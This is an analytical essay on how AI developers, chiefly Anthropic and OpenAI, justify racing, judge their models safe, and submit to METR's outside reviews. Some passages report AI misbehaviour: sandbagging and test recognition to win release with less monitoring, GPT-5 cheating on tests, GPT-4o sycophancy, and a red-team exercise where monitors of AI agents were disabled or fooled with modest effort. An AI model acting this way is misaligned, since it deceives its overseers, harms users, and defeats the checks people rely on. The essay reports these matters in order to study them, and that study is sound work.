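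This differs from moral licensing, because the staff in Zarkesh's account think weakening a safeguard is the right thing to do. They would feel no guilt, and appeals to their conscience might make them more determined to stay ahead.

The argument also affects how developers see their competitors. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of anyone else who might lead. This gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors' intentions, especially Altman's, because its own acceleration would be harder to justify on safety grounds if it thought better of them.

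He sees the same incentive in individuals, including himself. People whose identity rests on altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. In his words, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Working with intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who shared his biases made those biases harder to see, and he says he did not recognise the extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left.

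Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend), for allowing embedded evaluators, and for delaying its next large training run. But he believes these measures don't make up for how much Anthropic has sped up the race. In his view, it advanced the frontier and pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on building self-improving AI. It also helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation. He adds that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" attitude towards competitors and China has made cooperation harder.

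The letter is one former employee's testimony. Zarkesh says safety policies gave way to competition, for example when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause under certain conditions and when it resumed offering zero data retention, which means keeping no record of how a customer uses its models. Both decisions are public, and commercial pressure alone could explain them. The letter is more useful as a first-hand description of how the reasoning felt from inside, and Zarkesh had little to gain by admitting that he had reasoned the same way.

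### From doubting capabilities research to self-improvement

Zarkesh says Anthropic's strategy changed in stages. At first the company was unsure whether it should do any research to make models more capable. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work.

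The public record gives little support for the first stage. Amodei already put capability first when he described the company's goal in its 2021 announcement, which doesn't sound like doubt about capabilities research. The founders may have had private doubts, but Zarkesh arrived more than three years later and could know of them only through colleagues.

The second stage has better support. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to advance the rate of progress. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it first for safety research, and gone ahead with release once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic may have lost a good deal by waiting, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the best-known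 AI company in the world.

But Anthropic was already preparing to compete at the frontier. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the company had told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In July, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that Anthropic strongly believed leading on safety required building advanced models, not just theoretical work. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic advertised that its largest model beat its competitors on most common tests.

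The 2023 statement is hard to reconcile with Amodei's 2026 admission that being ahead accelerates the field. Amodei says Anthropic's theory of change "remains the same today". That may be true of the broad idea that careful developers can improve the industry, but the company no longer claims to avoid speeding up progress.

The third stage depends on what Zarkesh means by self-improvement. Amodei called the full version, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", in a passage quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so Anthropic does not publicly endorse that version. But it uses Claude heavily to build later versions of Claude, and in June 2026 it said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged. Zarkesh worked at the company during this period, so he is a better witness to this stage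 than to the earlier ones, but nobody else has publicly confirmed that colleagues thought the goal desirable.

Anthropic has also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company. The difference between the two figures fits Zarkesh's account, because a longer wait would put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage if no other company adopted one. The difference would also make sense if Anthropic were trying out a rule before asking others to follow it. If Anthropic lengthened its own wait while Congress did nothing, that would count against Zarkesh's account.

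### An invented example

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful AI system. Alder's leaders put the risk of disaster at 5% if Alder leads and 10% if Birch does. By pushing ahead, Alder can raise its chance of leading from 50% to 90%. But pushing ahead also speeds up the whole field, which adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk whichever company leads.

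The gain is 40% of the five-point difference between the companies, or 2 points. That is more than the 1.5 points of added risk, so Alder's leaders push ahead and expect to lower the total risk by half a point. If their estimates are right, this is a good decision.

If Birch's true figure is 7%, the gain is only 40% of two points, or 0.8 points, and the push raises the total risk by 0.7 points. Alder's leaders would have caused this harm by misjudging Birch's figure by three points, when they can't see Birch's internal safety work.

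Pushing helps only if the gap between the two companies' figures is more than 3.75 points (1.5 divided by 0.4). Alder's leaders could also judge their own company too generously. If Alder's figure should have been 6.5%, pushing would do harm even with Birch at 10%.

Birch's leaders may reason in the same way, with the names reversed. Both companies then push, neither gains a lead, and the risk rises by 3 points. This is the total risk in each case, using the estimates of Alder's leaders:

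| | Birch holds back | Birch pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| Alder pushes | 7.0% | 10.5% |

Alder's leaders calculate that pushing lowers the risk by half a percentage point whatever Birch does. They therefore push, Birch does too, and the risk ends up at 10.5%. By Alder's own estimates, that is worse than the 10% it would have faced if nobody had pushed and Birch had been certain to lead. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best given the other's choice and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

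An agreement to hold back would save both companies those 3 points, but each would have to trust the other to keep it. That is hard when each company is pushing because it thinks the other is careless. Zarkesh has the same worry about real negotiations to slow down AI. There will be reasonable arguments against almost any method of slowing down, and he doubts that even Anthropic could tell which of its objections came from competitive interest.

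Nobody can measure the real values of these numbers. A lead may also be worth less than the example assumes, since the second company might build an equally dangerous system a few months later. But a company could use its lead to spend more time on safety, which would make the lead worth more.

Some evidence suggests that both leading companies have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the error OpenAI's models make in predicting text at the end of pre-training has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. METR, the independent testing organisation that published the analysis, also spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to 新浪科技's *研究者离职后公开信爆火*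 (2026), a Chinese report on Zarkesh's letter. These measures are too different to compare directly. The example predicts this acceleration if both companies push, but it would also happen if AI tools had made research faster for everyone, and METR thinks such tools explain much of Anthropic's gain.

### Reasons to lead anyway

One reply to Zarkesh is that the competitors exist whatever Anthropic does. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would carry on, and many of Anthropic's researchers would probably go to work for them. The table partly supports this reply, because if Birch pushes anyway, Alder does better by pushing too. But the reply assumes that competitors don't react to what Anthropic does. If Anthropic's launches make OpenAI and Google hurry, as Zarkesh believes, then Anthropic is causing part of the danger it is guarding against.

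Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, thinks Anthropic also makes the whole industry look respectable. "If they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI", he said in a debate quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). This claim is hard to test, but legislators may well find it harder to ban a technology when the people who warn about it most also sell it.

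Another reply is that influence requires a leading position. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that Amodei hoped Anthropic's growing weight would help him influence the industry's direction. This is plausible because legislators have more reason to listen to a company that builds the best models, and competitors have more reason to copy it.

But Amodei's footnote weakens this reply. If the race to the top also works from second place, leading adds only the extra influence that first place brings. For the push to be worthwhile in the example with Birch at 7%, that extra influence would have to lower the total risk by more than 1.75 points whenever Alder led. Mowshowitz also argues that a company can race to the top from second or joint first place.

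OpenAI's recent conduct partly supports both sides. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction-error figures that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he proposed them as a common yardstick for safety standards and linked to Amodei's first essay on slowing down. Anthropic had evidently influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI was now setting the example for Anthropic to follow. Amodei praised the disclosure in one sentence and did not say whether Anthropic would publish its own figures.

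The strongest reply is that a developer may be right to distrust a competitor. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the risks of very powerful models, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said the company was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI and seen its leaders up close. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI* quotes Amodei as since saying that there was no point arguing with people when "you don't trust them".

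Zarkesh accepts part of this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on the letter, he said that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has historical reasons and that OpenAI's attitude to some risks had frightened him too. After hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, AI safety workers and journalists, he now thinks he judged Altman too harshly. Those people may have given him a better picture, but employees of a competitor also have reasons to make a good impression on someone who has just left Anthropic.

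OpenAI may also have changed since 2024. In September 2026 Pachocki said that racing to build self-improving models was risky, and that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules, as Fortune (2026) reported. Statements like these are easy to make, and Anthropic's leaders could reasonably wait to see what OpenAI did. But they also have to decide what would change their minds, because otherwise nothing OpenAI did could count in its favour.

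The case for distrust may be stronger with China, where Amodei worries about the state as well as the companies. In February 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he said that the arrival of the Chinese developer DeepSeek concerned him, but that people were "way overreacting" to it and that it had made some important innovations. He did not sound dogmatic there, although that is how Zarkesh describes Anthropic's attitude.

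### Signs that a company misjudges its rivals

Repeatedly underestimating competitors would be evidence of bias, but a low opinion of a competitor isn't enough, since the competitor may deserve it. Staff could test for bias by writing down forecasts about their competitors, such as whether OpenAI will publish a promised report on time or delay a model that fails a test. One overly pessimistic forecast would be weak evidence, but it would be strong evidence if most of 30 were too pessimistic, especially if the same people were too optimistic about their own company.

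Another test would borrow a method from Castilla and Benard, who swapped the man's and the woman's reviews in their bonus experiments. Staff could read about a safety measure, such as publishing sensitive training data. Half would be told that their own company took it, and half that a competitor did. If one group called it sincere and the other called it a competitive tactic, they would be judging the company's name rather than the measure.

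According to 新浪科技, Zarkesh thinks Anthropic tends to see OpenAI's disclosure as a tactic. But he had left Anthropic about three months earlier, so he could not have watched his former colleagues react. He also concedes that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a slowdown based on prediction error, which would make some suspicion reasonable. He criticises OpenAI's leaders too, because Altman and Brockman's essay did not respond to Anthropic's proposed speed limits or mention its recent concessions. Both companies had reason to avoid advertising a competitor's good work, so their silence is weak evidence of bias in either.

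Unbiased judges should also think better of a competitor when it does something good. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and did not work for Anthropic, had accused OpenAI of recklessness in 2024. He later thanked it for publishing its figures and added "More than Anthropic did!" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's staff would show the same willingness if they sometimes lowered their estimate of the risk from OpenAI and said so, even when it weakened the case for their own next launch.

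People who have worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic could help researchers compare the two, provided the researchers asked people who moved in each direction. People who left OpenAI for Anthropic often did so because they distrusted OpenAI, so their opinions alone are weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if people who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI agreed with them.

Embedded evaluators could provide the most direct evidence, because one organisation might work inside two competing developers. It could ask each company's safety staff to estimate how often the other's models break out of their test environments, or how long the other takes to fix a known fault, and compare the estimates with its own findings. It would need both companies' permission to publish the comparison. A company that justified its lead by its competitors' carelessness would have good reason to agree, since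 the results might prove it right.

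## How developers judge their own models safe

A company that justifies its lead by its own carefulness has to decide whether its models are safe. Its staff design the tests, run them, interpret the results and write the public account. Some of the choices this involves can't be settled by testing, and people who think of themselves as careful may trust their own judgment on these.

### From choosing tests to publishing a report

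Staff first decide which dangers to test for and how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. Nobody can test for everything, so a team has to decide when to stop. A team that is sure of its good intentions may stop too soon because it assumes that honest testers would have found a serious problem.

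Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models might recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believed. They might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, whether on a person's instructions or by their own choice. One motive would be to get the model released, or released with less monitoring. A developer that trusted its model because it trusted the people who trained it would have had little reason to publish this, so the passage counts in Anthropic's favour.

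Developers can be wrong about their safeguards too. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. It then retroactively raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. During those months, the company had judged its own safety partly by relying on faulty filters. Engineers at any company can make that mistake. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic disclosed, but would not have expected the company to admit to them all.

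Staff then compare the results with the capability thresholds in the company's safety framework. This works best when the model fails, because a model that can't do the easy version of a dangerous task is almost certainly below the threshold. Once a model passes nearly every test, the tests are saturated and no longer show how much more it can do. By August 2026, Anthropic's best tests of whether its models could automate research had saturated. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low", though with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is.

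As an extra safeguard, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the one at which it would call a model dangerous. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, quote Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Announcing an alert is easier than announcing that a model is dangerous, so a company has less reason to dispute its own results. Newman and colleagues still think that private companies should not alone decide what is "safe enough".

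When test results are saturated or ambiguous, developers often ask their staff to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 to support its argument that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research and development (R&D) in any field was very low. METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and its framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

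METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore right, but its report hadn't established it. One miscounted answer may be a simple mistake, although a negative answer presumably helped the company's case. People who expect a reassuring result are less likely to recount.

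Surveys of this kind have a wider problem because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR found that 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then. But wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, cited the trial as a reason to doubt an earlier Anthropic system card, in which heavy users of its models reported a median productivity gain of 2x. Overestimating this gain would make the company look closer to danger than it was, so trusting the staff's estimates does not always favour the company.

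At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, then have to sign off. McCandlish is a co-founder who says he also leads much of the company's safety work, so he judges work that he partly directs. He presumably understands it better than any outsider, but he would also find it harder to conclude that his colleagues had done it badly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that "the central principle is trust" under this version of the policy, since the company can go ahead whenever it finds its own argument strong enough and can rewrite the policy at any time.

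Finally, the company publishes its findings. A system card describes one model's testing and behaviour and usually comes out with the model. A risk report covers the dangers from all of a company's models and, at Anthropic, comes out every three to six months. The writers choose what to emphasise, but even a frank document may change little. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, which it began to release in September 2026. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who read the card closely could see that things were badly wrong, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Robinson has since resigned, saying that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. This is one former employee's view, but he knew what had gone into the reports.

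### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has described in detail how one of its own assessments went wrong. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began restoring the older version on 28 April.

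OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, because people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

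Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model to see how it behaves, said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on sycophancy at the time, but the tests that a model had to pass before release didn't include one for it.

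OpenAI's testers had noticed a real problem but couldn't measure it, while the people who wanted to release the update had good numbers. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers were in a similar position to the NASA engineers who had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

It is less clear that a safety-focused self-image influenced the decision. OpenAI didn't write that anyone had trusted the model because good people had made it. Happy users are also good for business, so commercial optimism explains the decision about as well. But OpenAI's compulsory safety tests were mostly about malicious people using the model to do harm, and this model harmed ordinary users by being agreeable. People who think of danger as something that bad actors cause can easily overlook the harm an overly agreeable product does.

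OpenAI published its account within a week of the rollback, and it covered the decision as well as the technical cause. The company promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a changed personality, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics looked good, and it planned to add tests for sycophancy. But users had found the problem first, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. Outsiders could check whether it later added the tests, but they would find it much harder to learn whether a tester's hunch has stopped a release since then, because the public doesn't hear about most releases that a company postpones.

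### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The best way to see how much a company's judgement depends on trust is to have someone who doesn't share its self-image examine the same evidence. METR has done this at Anthropic several times since 2025.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without the passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it again received non-public evidence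 and compared it with its own measurements of the model. In May, METR criticized the staff survey in the February report.

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Anthropic had just raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the reviewers questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

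The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could detect weak reasoning in it but not problems that Anthropic had omitted or overlooked. Their agreement therefore shows that Anthropic's conclusion followed reasonably well from the evidence it chose to present, but it is a weaker sign that this evidence was complete.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

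Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) describes the threshold as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. METR's two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is serious, but the warning only helps if the company admits that it has been triggered.

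Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a factor just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

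Anthropic's staff had therefore reached nearly the same number as METR, so faith in themselves does not seem to have distorted their private report. The larger gap was between that report and what the public could read. Caution about publicity explains that gap better than self-deception does, especially at a company about to sell shares. But the wording "less than two" also put the company on the favorable side of its own rule, and people who think of their company as careful may not ask why they chose it.

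### Measuring the acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, separately estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer program or another AI model can mark. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

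METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied data on computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

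That interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its old scores suggest, which would make the recent change look too big, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves.

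METR was more confident that computing power had not caused the acceleration, because the amount Anthropic used to train its models was growing no faster than before. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, but called this substantially uncertain.

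Staff interviews and polls supported the guess, but not very strongly. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A METR survey of 349 technical workers earlier in 2026 found a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubted the size of even that figure. Anthropic's staff do have better models, but if they were really 12 times as productive, the company would probably have more than doubled its speed, unless something else was holding it back, such as the computing power available for experiments.

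Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, instead started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and all of them implied that AI had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and no one else had checked the mathematics. Doubling researchers' output also doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress, since many experiments still have to wait for computer chips.

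Anthropic had published lower figures a few weeks earlier. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave an estimate of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz, and the card for a model in its smaller Haiku line gave about 1.7.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | Below 2 | Effect of AI on its research, models up to 15 July |
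| Anthropic's private August report | Just below 2, plausibly above | The same |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Models up to September |
| Anthropic's Haiku system card | About 1.7 | Test scores, without the newest internal models |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Test scores, with the newest internal models |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 | Test scores |
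| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Test scores, interviews and internal data |

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, whose scores made the recent slope steeper. Someone who saw only the released models could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic's progress had hardly sped up. Most of the gap between METR's figure and those in the system cards therefore comes from differences in the evidence used, and all of Anthropic's published figures fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

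METR also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected a substantial one, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent outside researcher, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People with no stake in Anthropic's reputation thus made the same mistake as the company, and a larger one, so a company that underestimates its own speed isn't necessarily flattering itself.

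Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold also depends on how strictly one reads the rule. If AI has to cause the doubling, METR's numbers fall slightly short, because 80% of the gain in speed would put the effect of AI at about 1.8. If a doubling from any cause counts, Anthropic was roughly at the threshold in October. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed". The estimates are too uncertain for anyone to be sure which side of 2 the company is on. It would be safer to put the safeguards in place while the answer is still unclear, since they take time to build.

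### What Anthropic let METR publish

Anthropic invited METR in and had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR wrote. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

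METR takes no payment for this work, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mainly for data analysis. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive to share, and the interviews excluded some topics.

The terms have varied a good deal from one review to another.

| Review | What METR saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company risk report, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Approve which non-public evidence appeared, without editorial control |
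| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact the review (it did neither) |
| Anthropic's automated R&D section and acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data, staff interviews and the private risk report | Redact any non-public information (it removed most of the best evidence) |

Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to their October review after Anthropic commented on it, but did not change their conclusions. The review's terms were formally the stricter ones, because Anthropic could have stopped publication. They did METR no harm, partly because the reviewers had seen little sensitive material, and a company will want to remove more from a review when it has shown the reviewers more.

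McCandlish defended the redactions on the day METR published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information. He also said it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still weighing it. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

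The roadmap argument is reasonable. If METR had described which training methods were working best, competitors could have copied them, which should concern anyone who wants the whole field to slow down. But there are commercial and safety reasons for removing the same passages, so outsiders can't tell how much each influenced the decision. An investor would probably want most of them removed too, and Anthropic was to list its shares two weeks later.

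One test is whether Anthropic would accept the same argument from OpenAI. If OpenAI had allowed a review, removed most of the evidence and said this was for everyone's safety, many people at Anthropic would surely have been suspicious. Later that month OpenAI published the prediction-error figures for its own models, which shows that a developer can reveal something about its speed without explaining how it achieved that speed. But a curve of falling errors reveals less than an explanation of why they fell, and Anthropic may have removed mostly explanations.

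METR knew the redacted facts, but the redactions kept others from checking its reading of them, and METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. Even a complete report might not have settled the matter, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also wants Congress to subpoena the full version, which would meet McCandlish's concern about competitors if Congress kept it secret.

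### Embedded evaluators and reviews at other developers

Neither of METR's autumn reviews came out of the embedded-evaluator commitment Anthropic made in September. McCandlish said the acceleration work was separate and had begun well before the commitment. Jurkovic and colleagues also started their review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements. They didn't have the access described in the announcement, and they expect different terms in future.

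An earlier project shows more clearly what an embedded evaluator can find. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026), the researcher, posing as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Nobody could have learned these things from reading a risk report, and Anthropic's staff could easily have gone on believing that the monitors were harder to fool than they were.

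OpenAI has also let METR examine its models before release. For GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and found many cases of the model cheating on tests. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence, but it had to trust OpenAI that they were accurate. METR also assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and advised on OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download.

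These were mostly reviews of one model at a time. By November 2025, METR (2025) was planning to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and a review timed for a product launch can miss that period. Anthropic's three unreleased models are an example.

METR's first company-wide exercise covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside these companies, including what harm the agents could do, why they might try and whether anyone would stop them. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company and then asked which non-public evidence it could publish. METR stated that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions,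 apart from a few exceptions it identified. Meta, which makes no special claim to be careful, accepted the same terms as Anthropic.

Apart from that shared exercise, METR's list of its work in September 2026 included three reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, one of OpenAI's method for gpt-oss, and many tests of individual models from both companies, but no review devoted to Google or Meta. On this evidence, Anthropic has accepted more outside checks than its competitors, at least from METR, though a safety-focused self-image might have led it to think it needed fewer. Some of the findings METR published embarrassed Anthropic. Governments and other organisations also test models, so METR's list alone can't rank the companies properly.

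No other developer has an equivalent of METR's acceleration estimate. OpenAI said in 2026 that it was "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but outsiders have only OpenAI's own account of how close it is.

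## Safety rules that developers write and revise themselves

A finding that a model is dangerous restricts a company only if the company has to act on it. AI developers decide when they have to act by writing their own safety frameworks, which they can later revise. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026, according to GovAI, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on the idea.

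### What Anthropic's policy commits it to

Anthropic's promises vary widely in strength. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised unconditionally to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and to publish regular risk reports. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it called "not hard commitments". It recommended measures for the whole industry at each capability threshold, but said it could not commit to taking them alone.

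Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system. The goal was probably not trivial, since Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success at the start, but Anthropic itself ran the comparison that determined whether it had succeeded.

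Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can't veto changes, but it can appoint some of the directors who vote on them. Anthropic must publish the revised policy and a record of what changed by the day the revision takes effect, but it doesn't have to give earlier notice. It could therefore loosen a rule on the day that rule would have stopped a release and still comply with its policy.

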